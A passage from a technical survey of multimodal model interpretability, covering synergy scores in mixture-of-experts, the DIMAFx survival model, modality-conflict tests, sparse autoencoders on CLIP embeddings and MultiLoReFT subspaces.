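$$\Delta_{uv}(S) = f(S\cup\{u,v\}) - f(S\cup\{u\}) - f(S\cup\{v\}) + f(S)$$

over random sets $S$ of other active features, where $f$ is the expert's score for the correct class. This is the joint effect again, now for one word and one patch. For redundancy, let $g_{uv}$ be the gain from adding both features to $S$, and $g_{\max}$ the larger of the gains from adding only one. The redundancy score is

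$$R_{uv} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_S[\max(0,\min(g_{uv}, g_{\max}))]}{1 + \mathbb{E}_S\,|g_{uv} - g_{\max}|}.$$

In this example, a film poster shows a piano, the plot summary contains the word "piano", and there is a single set $S$. The first three columns of numbers are invented gains in the score for "music".

| Case | Poster piano alone | Word alone | Both | $\Delta$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
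| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Only the two together help | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The word is irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a flaw in the redundancy score. The score is just as high for an irrelevant word as for one that could replace the picture, because it uses only the larger of the two single gains. A negative $\Delta$ would distinguish the two cases.

Switching features off in a trained model tests whether the model uses them. Kim and colleagues masked 5% of the pairs formed from each expert's most important features. On app screens, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 48.0% when they chose the pairs with the highest synergy scores, and to 51.4% when they chose pairs at random. The difference was small on film genres, where the F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones, fell from 0.679 to 0.560 with the highest-scoring pairs and to 0.570 with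 random pairs. These results come from one trained model per data set. Masking a pair also removes what each feature contributes by itself, so the larger drop for high-scoring pairs may not come from synergy.

In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, the same group (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) then checked whether the weights go to the right experts. They generated data in which they knew how the label depended on two modalities. With four experts, an even split would give each one 25% of the weight.

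| The label depends on | Weight on the correct expert | With decorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| The first modality only | 30.7% | 41.6% |
| The second modality only | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| A signal copied into both | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| A combination of both | 16.1% | 27.0% |

Decorrelation, an additional penalty on similarity between the experts' internal representations, helps in every case, but most of the weight still goes to the wrong experts. Using the weights to measure synergy would therefore give badly wrong results on this data.

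Park, Ding and Guo (2026), in *Understanding Structured Health Data through Interaction-Aware Mixture-of-Experts*, trained I2MoE on records of 129,401 hospital admissions for stroke to predict muscle rigidity. They gave it several representations of the same record instead of separate modalities. In one version the synergy and redundancy experts received a lot of weight, yet a model trained without them did just as well. Both models had a 0.771 probability of ranking a patient with rigidity above one without it. Because this comparison involves retraining, it shows that the two experts were unnecessary, but not whether the original model relied on them. Park and colleagues sensibly treat the weights as a description of how the model allocates its prediction, not as evidence of synergy or redundancy.

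### DIMAFx: from a risk score to individual patients

DIMAFx, the cancer survival model whose independence check appeared in the previous section, goes further in connecting the separated parts to recognisable biology. Eijpe and colleagues designed it so that every feature has a name before the modalities are combined.

Software cuts each tissue slide into small patches, a pretrained network turns the patches into vectors, and a statistical model sorts the vectors into 16 groups called prototypes, W0 to W15. For each prototype, DIMAFx receives the average vector and the proportion of the slide's patches in that group. A pathologist labelled the prototypes by looking at typical patches. For example, W8 is solid tumour, and W7 is mostly fat with some stroma, the supporting tissue around a tumour. The gene data consist of 50 pathways, R0 to R49, each a set of genes involved in the same process.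 For example, R13 is the late response to oestrogen.

Self-attention then exchanges information among the slide prototypes, and separately among the pathways, to produce the two modality-specific parts. Cross-attention between prototypes and pathways produces two shared parts. Each of the 66 original features therefore appears twice, for example as "Specific W8" and "Shared W8". DIMAFx condenses each part into one vector with a weighted average, and a linear head turns the four vectors into a risk score. The separation loss applies between the two specific parts and between the specific and shared parts.

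Eijpe and colleagues trained DIMAFx on four cohorts from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data, with 928 breast, 423 bladder, 463 lung and 346 kidney slides. They measured performance by the C-index, the proportion of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who died sooner had the higher risk score. Random guessing would give 0.5. Many patients were still alive when follow-up ended, which can inflate the C-index, so they also calculated a corrected version.

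| Model | C-index, all four cancers | Corrected | C-index, breast | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex only | 0.496 | 0.562 | 0.491 | 0.611 |
| DIMAFx, slides only | 0.653 | 0.619 | 0.699 | 0.627 |
| DIMAFx, genes only | 0.666 | 0.592 | 0.675 | 0.505 |
| DIMAFx without separation loss | 0.700 | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.556 |
| DIMAFx | 0.708 | 0.641 | 0.760 | 0.553 |

On average, both modalities together predict survival better than either one alone, and separating the parts does not reduce accuracy. DIMAFx also divided patients into high-risk and low-risk groups whose survival differed significantly in all four cancers. Its results are weakest for breast cancer, where only about 59 of the 928 slides come from patients with a recorded death from the disease, and DIMAFx does worse than age and sex alone on the corrected measure. Eijpe and colleagues nevertheless chose this cohort for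 their detailed analysis, which uses one of five trained models. The analysis can show how that model works, but it is much weaker evidence about what determines survival.

In the breast model, the shared version of a feature generally had a larger Shapley value than the specific version. This fits the overall result that the shared parts receive about three quarters of the credit. *Disentangled and Interpretable Multimodal Attention Fusion for Cancer Survival Prediction* (Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in DIMAF, an earlier version of the model, and suggests that many predictive features are inherently shared.

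The Shapley values are weak evidence for that. When DIMAFx is trained without the separation loss, its modality-specific parts receive most of the credit, yet it predicts almost as well. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore differ on whether the shared or the specific parts get most of the credit for predictions about the same tumours.

Among the specific features, the pathways all had low values. Only slide prototypes showing fat, stroma and immune cells had higher values, especially W7, W4 and W15. Eijpe and colleagues infer that the tissue around the tumour carries predictive information that the pathways lack. That is plausible, but the 50 pathways leave out many genes, so the full gene data could still contain this information. It is also unclear what information the model uses from this tissue. The specific feature W7 draws mainly on other fat and stroma prototypes, but neither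 the typical patches nor the amount of such tissue explained the risk scores.

Shared W8 is easier to interpret. Among the pathways, it gives the most attention to R13, and Eijpe and colleagues follow this pair to individual patients:

- **Patients 168 and 76** have similar Shapley values for W8, and both tumours look intermediate in grade. Patient 168's tumour lacks the oestrogen receptor and shows lower R13 activity, while patient 76's tumour has the receptor. The model gives patient 76 a much lower risk.
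- **Patients 52 and 132** have similar values for R13, and both tumours lack the receptor. Patient 52's tumour grows in solid sheets and looks high-grade, while patient 132's forms glands and has more uniform cells. The model gives patient 52 the higher risk.

Both comparisons agree with what doctors know about breast cancer, but they do not prove that the model combines W8 with R13. Attention weights show how the model mixes its features, but not how the mixture affects the output. The patients in each pair also differ in many other features. Eijpe and colleagues plot the Shapley values of W8 against those of R13 and find that predicted risk rises along the diagonal. But Shapley values add up to the prediction, so patients with high values for both features will tend to have a high predicted risk even if the features never interact.

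The most important shared feature, R48, has no clear biological interpretation. It combines information from the slide, mainly from tumour prototypes, with genes that become less active when KRAS, a cancer-related gene, is switched on. Patient 179 had a high-grade tumour, many patches of the tumour prototype W0 and roughly average R48 activity, yet W0 lowered the predicted risk. Eijpe and colleagues suggest that R48 may reflect subtypes of breast cancer, but acknowledge that what it encodes "remains an open question at this stage".

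### Which input supplied the shared information?

Even the name "Shared W8" can mislead. In the formula for DIMAF, whose fusion method DIMAFx adopts, the shared feature for a slide prototype is a row of

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{slide}}K_{\text{genes}}^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V_{\text{genes}} .$$

The slide determines the weights, but the vectors the model adds up, $V_{\text{genes}}$, come from the genes. Shared W8 is therefore a mixture of pathway information that W8 helps to select. The formula does not restrict this mixture to information that the slide also contains. The gene-specific features may have low Shapley values partly because gene-only information reaches the prediction through the "shared" part.

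A perfect shared part would not solve the problem. Suppose an image and a text both contain a factor that is 0 or 1, and the shared part contains only this factor. Three models use the factor to make their predictions. The first takes it from the image, the second takes it from the text, and the third averages the two.

| Source of the factor | Both inputs indicate 1 | Both indicate 0 | Image 1, text 0 | Image 0, text 1 |
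|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three models agree on every matching pair, and the shared part gets full credit in each. No measure based only on their outputs for matching pairs can distinguish them, however many pairs it uses. For example, Shapley values computed by filling in only matching inputs give the image and the text equal credit in all three models. We need pairs whose image and text conflict to find out which input supplied the factor.

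People who can read the model's internals can sometimes trace the shared information to a modality. If each modality has its own shared vector and the head is linear, the weights show which vector the head uses. But many models merge the shared vectors first. DMVAE's product of experts, for example, gives more weight to the more certain encoder, so each modality's contribution can change from one input to the next. Suppose the image encoder estimates 1, the text encoder estimates 0, and the image estimate is four times as precise. Ignoring the prior, the merged value is 0.8. If blurring the image makes the two estimates equally precise, the merged value falls to 0.5.

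Experiments on large vision-language models show a similar dependence. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired images with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models what one of the two inputs showed. It found some attention heads that shift the internal representation towards one modality, and others that promote the answer from whichever modality the question asks about. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) reports that a model becomes less likely to follow a modality as its uncertainty about that modality grows relative to the other. It measures the model's underlying preference by the relative uncertainty at which the model follows both modalities equally often.

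In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), a model's accuracy on the image alone fell gradually as the image was degraded, but when a conflicting text was present, the model's answers switched sharply from the image to the text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that even a change in image preprocessing, with the model's weights frozen, can shift which modality the model relies on. A statement such as "this model follows the text" therefore needs to specify the inputs and their quality.

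Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use conflicts between the image and the text to score how much each contributes to a single prediction. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), uses generative models to edit the image and the text until the prediction changes. It then combines the original image with the edited text, and the edited image with the original text. In the three-model example, if the original inputs both indicate 1 and the edited ones both indicate 0, CMA gives the image a score of 1 and the text a score of 0 for the first model, the reverse for the second, and 0.5 each for the third.

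Hasić and colleagues tested CMA on classifiers trained to use only a digit in an image or only a number in a text. CMA identified the right modality for all 100 inputs to each classifier, as did InterSHAP, which also separates joint effects. MM-SHAP did so for 97% of the text classifier's inputs but only 28% of the image classifier's. The digit and the number were independent, so the experiment did not test the harder case in which both inputs contain the same factor. CMA is also slow, taking 45 to 71 seconds per input, and a successful edit is not necessarily realistic or medically meaningful.

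### Are conflicting inputs too unnatural?

The main objection to conflict tests also applies to Shapley values that fill in missing inputs at random. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) points out that spliced inputs break the relationships between features that hold in real data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as "dog". If a test blacks out pixels, its explanation of the classifier's label for a dog photograph will partly reflect this tendency.

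People can exploit the problem. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature such as race for real inputs but behave differently on unnatural ones. Shapley values computed from unnatural combinations of features are then zero for the sensitive feature.

A fourth model shows how this could affect the image-and-text example. It outputs 1 if both inputs indicate 1, and 0 otherwise. On matching pairs, it gives the same outputs as the other three. When the image indicates 1 and the text 0, it outputs 0 and appears to follow the text. When the values are reversed, it still outputs 0 but appears to follow the image. Testing only one direction would wrongly suggest that the model follows a single input, so conflict tests should always include both directions.

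But restricting the test to natural inputs does not help if the modalities always match. The four models are then indistinguishable by their outputs, and asking which input supplied the factor means asking what would happen if the inputs disagreed. That question matters in practice if the inputs sometimes disagree because of a wrong caption, an outdated report or a mix-up of tissue samples.

Real data often already contain conflicts between modalities. If one caption in ten names the wrong material, a researcher can use those examples to check whether the model's answers follow the photograph or the caption. Modalities that share information only approximately, such as slides and gene activity, disagree to some degree in many patients. These natural conflicts are the best place to start, although the examples may also be unusual in other ways, such as having poor image quality.

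When natural conflicts are too rare, swapping complete inputs between similar examples is usually better than blanking them, because each input is still realistic by itself. For DIMAFx, one could combine patient 168's slide with patient 76's gene activity, and vice versa. If the risk score for each combination were closer to that of the patient who supplied the genes, that would be direct evidence that the genes account for the difference between these two predictions. Swapping only the R13 genes would then test whether that pathway is responsible.

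## Finding shared and modality-specific features in a model already trained

CLIP turns each image or caption into a single vector, called an embedding, with no separate parts for shared and modality-specific information. Anyone with access to these embeddings can still break them down into simpler features without retraining the model, then check which features occur with images, text or both.

### Sparse autoencoders on joint embeddings

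The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space and that an embedding is a sum of a few such directions. For an embedding $x$, a common version computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b.$$

The encoder matrix $W$ gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $D$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding by adding up a few directions, weighted by their scores. A photograph's embedding might become 0.6 times "table" plus 0.5 times "glass" plus 0.3 times "white wall". Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ over a mixture of image and text embeddings. This objective doesn't use information about which embeddings come from images or which caption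 belongs to which photograph. Researchers name the features afterwards from the inputs that activate them most.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on embeddings from CLIP and three other vision-language models, using a large collection of captioned photographs called COCO. They sort the features by a modality score,

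$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

A feature that only images activate scores 1, a feature that only text activates scores 0, and a feature that both activate equally scores 0.5. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. Weighting each feature by its average activation made the pattern even stronger, so single-modality features account for nearly all of the reconstruction.

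Common features recur across training runs much more reliably than rare ones. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each from different random seeds, the average similarity between matched features was 0.16 overall, but 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which account for about 99% of all activation. A rare feature, such as one for yaks, may be meaningful but fail to appear when the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

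A feature can score 0.5 and still have different meanings in the two modalities, as would one that responds to photographs of glass tables and to captions about wooden ones. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, use a second measure to detect this. They use a separate multimodal model to measure how similar each image that activates a feature is to each text that activates it, then average these similarities, giving more weight to stronger activations. The result is low for the glass-and-wood feature and zero for a feature that responds to only one modality.

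### The modality gap and the modality split

The modality gap and the modality split are easy to confuse. The modality gap is the separation of image and text embeddings into different regions of the space, even though training pulls each photograph towards its caption. The embeddings of two unrelated photographs are typically closer together than those of a photograph and a text. The modality split occurs in SAE features, where the same concept activates one feature in photographs and a different one in captions.

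The split makes the modality score misleading. Suppose glass in a photograph activates feature 10, while the word "glass" in a caption activates feature 20. Feature 10 then scores 1, the same as a feature for the wall colour, but only the wall colour is specific to the photograph, because the captions never mention it. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes features that are unimodal in their activation from features that carry modality-specific information.

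Papadimitriou and colleagues found evidence that many single-modality features carry shared meaning. They used each feature's direction as a classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Many of the most active features separated the two well, but a substantial number did little better than chance, so their directions are almost unrelated to modality.

TopK selection can still make such a feature respond to only one modality. Suppose the "glass" direction scores 0.3 for both a photograph and its caption, and the SAE keeps two features per input. If the other scores are 0.5 and 0.2 for the photograph and 0.5 and 0.4 for the caption, the SAE keeps "glass" only for the photograph. The feature then looks image-only, although its direction fits both inputs equally well.

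To find pairs of features that belong together, Papadimitriou and colleagues calculate a bridge score for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$,

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\; D_i^\top D_j ,$$

where the average is over matching photographs and captions. The score is high if the two features tend to be active together and point in similar directions. An image feature for surfboards, for example, has strong links to a whole cluster of text features with related descriptions.

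### Why one concept gets two features

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the split is more than a side effect of selection. They write a photograph's embedding $x$ and its caption's embedding $y$ as

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i .$$

A paired image and text contain the same concepts in the same amounts $z_i$, but concept $i$ has the direction $\phi_i$ in images and $\psi_i$ in text. Lee and colleagues call a difference between the two directions cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

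With $n$ concepts there can be $2n$ directions. Their corollary shows that, for an SAE with at least $2n$ features, giving every direction its own feature minimises the reconstruction error to leading order as concepts become so rare that an embedding seldom contains more than one. Minimising this error can therefore lead the SAE to learn two "glass" features for one concept, so a feature that looks modality-specific may encode a shared concept.

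A smaller dictionary does not reliably solve the problem. With fewer than $2n$ features, some directions must share one, and a companion theorem shows that the best grouping depends on the angles between directions and how strongly the concepts are expressed, not on what the concepts mean. The image direction for glass might share a feature with the text direction for glass, or with the image direction for ice.

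Lee and colleagues tested whether the directions differ by training separate SAEs on image and text embeddings from CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They treated an image feature and a text feature as likely partners if their activations were strongly correlated across matching image-text pairs. They then measured the cosine distance between the two features' directions, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. More strongly correlated features tended to be closer, but even those with a correlation of at least 0.8 did not cluster near zero distance in any of the models. In CLIP, two features that both respond to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which is an angle of about 55 degrees. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern.

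Some of this distance may be estimation error, because the true directions are unknown and SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds differ in their rare features. Training two SAEs on images alone and comparing their baseball directions would show how large this error is. Lee and colleagues also prove that any modality gap implies at least one mismatched direction, but this is weak support because the proof assumes that a photograph and its caption contain exactly the same concepts. In real data, a wall colour that the caption omits would also create a gap.

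### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to force matching inputs to activate the same features during training. Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse penalty for each pair,

$$\sum_i \sqrt{(z_i^{\text{image}})^2 + (z_i^{\text{text}})^2}.$$

If a photograph and its caption each activate a different feature with strength 1, the penalty is 2, but if both activate the same feature with that strength, it is 1.41. Training also masks features at random, which further encourages the two inputs to use the same ones. Dhimoïla and colleagues instead reward similarity between the feature activations of matching inputs. They assume that a truly shared feature should have the same average squared activation in both modalities, an assumption they call Iso-Energy.

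Representing two different directions with one feature makes the SAE's reconstruction less accurate. If $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the directions, the best single direction lies halfway between them, and the SAE loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared length in each modality. For the baseball pair, $\rho = 0.58$, so the loss is 21%. Lee and colleagues prove that both penalties leave the features separate below a critical weight and merge them above it. If the group-sparse weight is much too high, the feature stops responding to either modality.

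These results assume that only one feature is active for each input. With two active features, an SAE can represent both baseball directions exactly and still have a shared feature. Let $c$ be the direction halfway between them and $d$ the direction of their difference. Then

$$\phi = 0.89\,c + 0.46\,d, \qquad \psi = 0.89\,c - 0.46\,d .$$

Since activations cannot be negative, the dictionary needs $c$, $d$ and $-d$. Photographs and captions of baseball both activate $c$, and each also activates either $d$ or $-d$, which marks its modality. Alignment therefore requires an extra active feature but does not worsen the reconstruction.

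Kaushik and colleagues prove a related general result. Any split dictionary that represents $n$ matching pairs with $K$ active features per input can be converted into one where every pair has overlapping features, with $K+1$ active features per input. But the conversion may add $n$ features, one for every training pair, so the result doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size with reusable shared concepts exists.

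*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit to replace the SAE's single feature-selection step with a sequence. The encoder picks the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. On CLIP, this method produced many more features with intermediate modality scores. Costa and colleagues suggest that once the early steps have accounted for modality-specific information, the remainder is mostly shared structure.

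It also reconstructed embeddings better than other SAEs with the same number of active features. However, it selects features greedily, so an early choice can be wrong for the embedding as a whole, and the method may be fragile when the data are very noisy. The intermediate scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they do not show that a feature means the same thing in images and text.

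Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, add structure to the image side only. Their SAE takes its input from the internal layers of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images and represents a photograph as a sequence of patch vectors. They group the patches into regions and train each feature to cover a whole region, with different regions using different features. This is meant to stop a "park bench" feature from also responding to the grass. The SAE still explained over 99% of the variance, and at one layer the overlap between features and regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594. At another layer, the share of features whose image and text explanations agreed rose by only 4.3%, which is unsurprising because the training objective never compares an image with its text.

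Lee and colleagues' own remedy is to train one SAE on images and another on text, calculate the correlation between every image feature and every text feature across matching pairs, and use a standard assignment algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. This only renumbers the text features, so it cannot affect their directions or the reconstruction. They compared the methods on CLIP with 32 active features and the same total number of parameters. The retrieval columns show how often the correct match came first when they compared only the feature activations. The task in the last column is to choose the right class name for a photograph.

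| Method | Reconstruction error, COCO | Image to caption | Caption to image | Classification, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

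The group-sparse penalty raises the reconstruction error by about 17%, while the Iso-Energy penalty barely changes it. For a pair like the baseball features, the critical Iso-Energy weight is in theory about 0.53, but Dhimoïla and colleagues use about 0.0001. Although the two versions of the loss are scaled differently, this default weight may be too low to merge such features. The comparison also does not test their full method, because it uses TopK, whereas they combine their penalty with matching pursuit.

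The advantage of matching separate SAEs depends on the setting. With 64 active features, the group-sparse SAE did slightly better than matching on image-to-caption retrieval (11.8% against 11.2%) and much better on classification (33.0% against 19.3%), as one would expect if sharing features has less of a downside when more can be active. On a large OpenCLIP model, matching gave almost no advantage in image-to-caption retrieval and was less accurate on classification than an ordinary shared SAE (42.4% against 50.9%). Matching had the lowest or joint-lowest reconstruction error in every setting.

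One-to-one matching also gives almost every feature a partner, including the feature for wall colour, which has no counterpart in the captions. Whether a pair counts as shared therefore has to depend on its correlation. Even highly correlated features can represent different concepts that tend to occur together, such as a baseball player in the photograph and the word "stadium" in the caption. And if one image feature corresponds to several text features, as with the surfboards, the matching keeps only one of them.

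An SAE could in principle use the same features for both modalities but give each feature a separate direction in each modality. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this design in *SAVERA*, with one sparse encoder and separate decoders, to connect a frozen image model to a frozen language model. They note that sharing numbered features does not by itself make each feature mean the same thing in both modalities, so they add losses that align the activations of matching inputs.

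### MultiLoReFT: adding separate parts to frozen encoders

SAEs produce thousands of features that someone then has to sort. Tonekaboni, Schuster and Uhler (2026), in *MultiLoReFT*, instead learn one shared and two modality-specific subspaces directly. They start from separate encoders that other researchers trained on a single modality each, and keep them frozen. If $h_i$ is the encoder's output for modality $i$, the new representation is

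$$\Phi_i = h_i + R_s^\top\big(f_{s,i}(h_i) - R_s h_i\big) + R_{m,i}^\top\big(f_{m,i}(h_i) - R_{m,i} h_i\big).$$

The matrix $R_s$ defines a low-dimensional subspace that both modalities share, and $R_{m,i}$ defines one specific to modality $i$. In each subspace, the formula replaces the encoder's output with that of a small trained network $f$. The shared part is $R_s\Phi_i$ and the specific part is $R_{m,i}\Phi_i$. If all the rows of the two matrices have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, these parts equal $f_{s,i}(h_i)$ and $f_{m,i}(h_i)$.

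The parts are therefore new representations built on top of the original encoders. They show what someone can extract from an encoder's output, but not how the encoder organises its information.

Training needs paired inputs but no labels, and uses three losses. An HSIC loss penalises dependence between each modality's shared and specific parts, and between the two specific parts. An orthogonality loss keeps the shared subspace perpendicular to the specific ones. An InfoNCE loss trains one modality's specific part and the other modality's shared part to identify the original encoder output together. This is similar to the second training step of DisentangledSSL. The method also removes directions with little weight during training, so users don't have to choose the subspace sizes.

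Tonekaboni and colleagues tested the separation by cross-probing. The first three rows of the table come from simulated data where chance is 25%. The next three come from CREMA-D, which contains video clips of actors speaking fixed sentences, and the last comes from photographs with English or French captions. For the clips, specific part 1 is the video and part 2 is the audio. For the captioned photographs, part 1 is the image and part 2 is the text.

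| Label | Where it belongs | Shared part | Specific part 1 | Specific part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, shared | Shared | 100.0% | 82.0% | 61.5% |
| Simulated, modality 1 | Specific 1 | 37.8% | 95.2% | 26.0% |
| Simulated, modality 2 | Specific 2 | 44.9% | 25.5% | 89.8% |
| Sentence spoken | Audio | 68.5% | 24.5% | 99.2% |
| Actor's race | Video | 50.1% | 85.7% | 50.6% |
| Actor's sex | Shared | 90.1% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
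| Caption language | Text | 77.2% | 50.5% | 99.7% |

Every label is easiest to predict from the part where it belongs, but considerable information still leaks into other parts. In the simulation, a probe recovers the shared label from MultiLoReFT's first modality-specific part with 82% accuracy. The two other separation methods leak more, with at least 99% accuracy from both specific parts. Without the independence loss, MultiLoReFT leaks just as much as they do, with 100% accuracy.

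In the real data, caption language is the clearest example of modality-specific information leaking into the shared part. You can't tell from a photograph whether its caption is in French, yet a probe can predict this from the shared part with 77% accuracy. The spoken sentence is a less clear example, because some of it may be readable from lip movements in the video. The shared part is an average over both modalities, so the probe can't be used to tell which one the information came from.

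We also cannot infer how many factors a subspace contains from its learned size. The simulation had two shared factors and two specific factors per modality, but the learned subspaces averaged between four and five dimensions.

Tonekaboni and colleagues joined $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ and trained a simple classifier on them. It recognised emotions in CREMA-D with 76.0% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the original encoder outputs joined in the same way. On humour detection it reached 61.1%, compared with 60.7% for the best of the simpler fusion methods. Separation did not reduce accuracy, but the choice of encoders affected it far more, and emotion accuracy fell to 46.0% with weaker encoders.

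These scores do not measure how much the classifier relies on the shared and specific parts. The classifier receives all of $\Phi_i$, including everything in $h_i$ that lies outside the learned subspaces. In CREMA-D, the subspaces shrank from 700 dimensions to about 32 for the shared one and just over 40 for each specific one, so most directions in the encoder's output belong to neither part. Replacing one part at a time in the trained classifier's input would show whether the classifier uses that part.

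### What removing or adding a feature shows

To find out whether a prediction uses a feature, one has to change the feature and observe the output.

For CLIP this is straightforward, because its prediction depends on the dot product of an image vector and a text vector. Suppose a photograph's embedding is $0.8\,\phi_{\text{glass}} + 0.6\,\phi_{\text{white wall}}$ and the candidate captions are $\psi_{\text{glass}}$ and $\psi_{\text{wood}}$. Suppose also that the two glass directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58 and all other pairs are perpendicular. The caption "glass" then scores $0.8 \times 0.58 = 0.46$ and "wood" scores 0. Subtracting the image feature for glass leaves both scores at 0, while subtracting the wall feature does not change which caption scores higher. Both image features have a modality score of 1, but only the glass feature matters for this prediction.

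Apart from bias terms, the bridge scores add up to the average similarity between the SAE's reconstructions of matching pairs. For a single photograph, the same arithmetic splits the difference between two captions' scores into contributions from pairs of features. These contributions exactly explain the difference in reconstructed scores, but not the part of CLIP's real scores that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

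Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all the unimodal features in their SAE, which closed the modality gap without harming performance. They conclude that the shared features carry the entire cross-modal signal. This contradicts Papadimitriou and colleagues, who find that pairs of unimodal features carry much of it.

Both results may be right about their own dictionaries. Dhimoïla and colleagues train their SAE to put common information into shared features, so it can work without the single-modality ones. In an ordinary SAE, nearly all activation belongs to single-modality features, so removing them would remove most of the embedding. The claim that CLIP relies on shared features is therefore partly a claim about the SAE. A result that holds across several kinds of SAE would be much stronger evidence about CLIP itself.

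Adding a feature, known as steering, tests whether it can change an embedding in the expected way. For each of 80 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues found the text feature most closely associated with it, then added the direction of the matched image feature to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object. They then searched for the photographs most similar to the changed embeddings. Their matched SAEs retrieved photographs containing the object more successfully than the alternatives. This supports the matching, because a feature chosen from captions led to the right objects in images. But it shows only that adding the direction can move an embedding towards "baseball". Testing whether CLIP relied on that direction when it matched an ordinary baseball photograph with its caption requires removing the feature.

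The evidence is weakest for models that generate answers. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found that images and text about the same concept activated some of the same features in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, but they describe this evidence as qualitative and preliminary. They also trained classifiers on SAE features from image encoders, and these were often more accurate than classifiers trained on the original embeddings. Because the classifiers are new models, their accuracy shows that the features are useful, but not that the original model used them. Liao and colleagues' overlap and agreement scores also do not test whether an answer depends on the features.

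A direct test would take a question that the model answers correctly, such as what the table is made of, and check whether the answer changes when the "glass" feature is removed from the image patches. Removing an unrelated feature of similar strength would provide a comparison. If the question or a caption also mentions glass, a split dictionary has a second feature for it on the text side. Removing only one of the two features may then leave the answer unchanged, so the test has to remove each one separately and then both together.

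## Splitting a model's output into single-modality and joint effects

People who can only query a model can't probe its embeddings or remove its features. But if the model returns a score for each answer, they can run it on chosen combinations of photographs and captions, then work out how much of a score comes from the photograph, how much from the caption, and how much depends on the combination of the two.

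### The additive decomposition

For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, such as a photograph and a caption, write the model's score as

$$M = g_1 + g_2 + g_{12},$$

where $g_1$ depends only on $x_1$, $g_2$ depends only on $x_2$, and $g_{12}$ can depend on both.

By itself this equation explains nothing, because anyone could set $g_1$ and $g_2$ to zero and put the whole score into the joint effect $g_{12}$. The missing condition is that $g_{12}$ must average to zero over either input while the other stays fixed:

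$$\mathbb{E}_{x_1}[g_{12}(x_1,x_2)] = 0 \text{ for every } x_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x_2}[g_{12}(x_1,x_2)] = 0 \text{ for every } x_1.$$

Whatever a photograph adds to the score on average, across all captions, then has to go into $g_1$.

Only one $g_{12}$ satisfies this condition. Averaging $M$ over the captions leaves $g_1(x_1) + \mathbb{E}[g_2]$, averaging over the photographs leaves $\mathbb{E}[g_1] + g_2(x_2)$, and averaging over both leaves $\mathbb{E}[g_1] + \mathbb{E}[g_2]$. Adding the first two averages and subtracting the third gives

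$$g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) = \mathbb{E}_{x_2}[M] + \mathbb{E}_{x_1}[M] - \mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}[M],$$

and $g_{12}$ is the rest of $M$.

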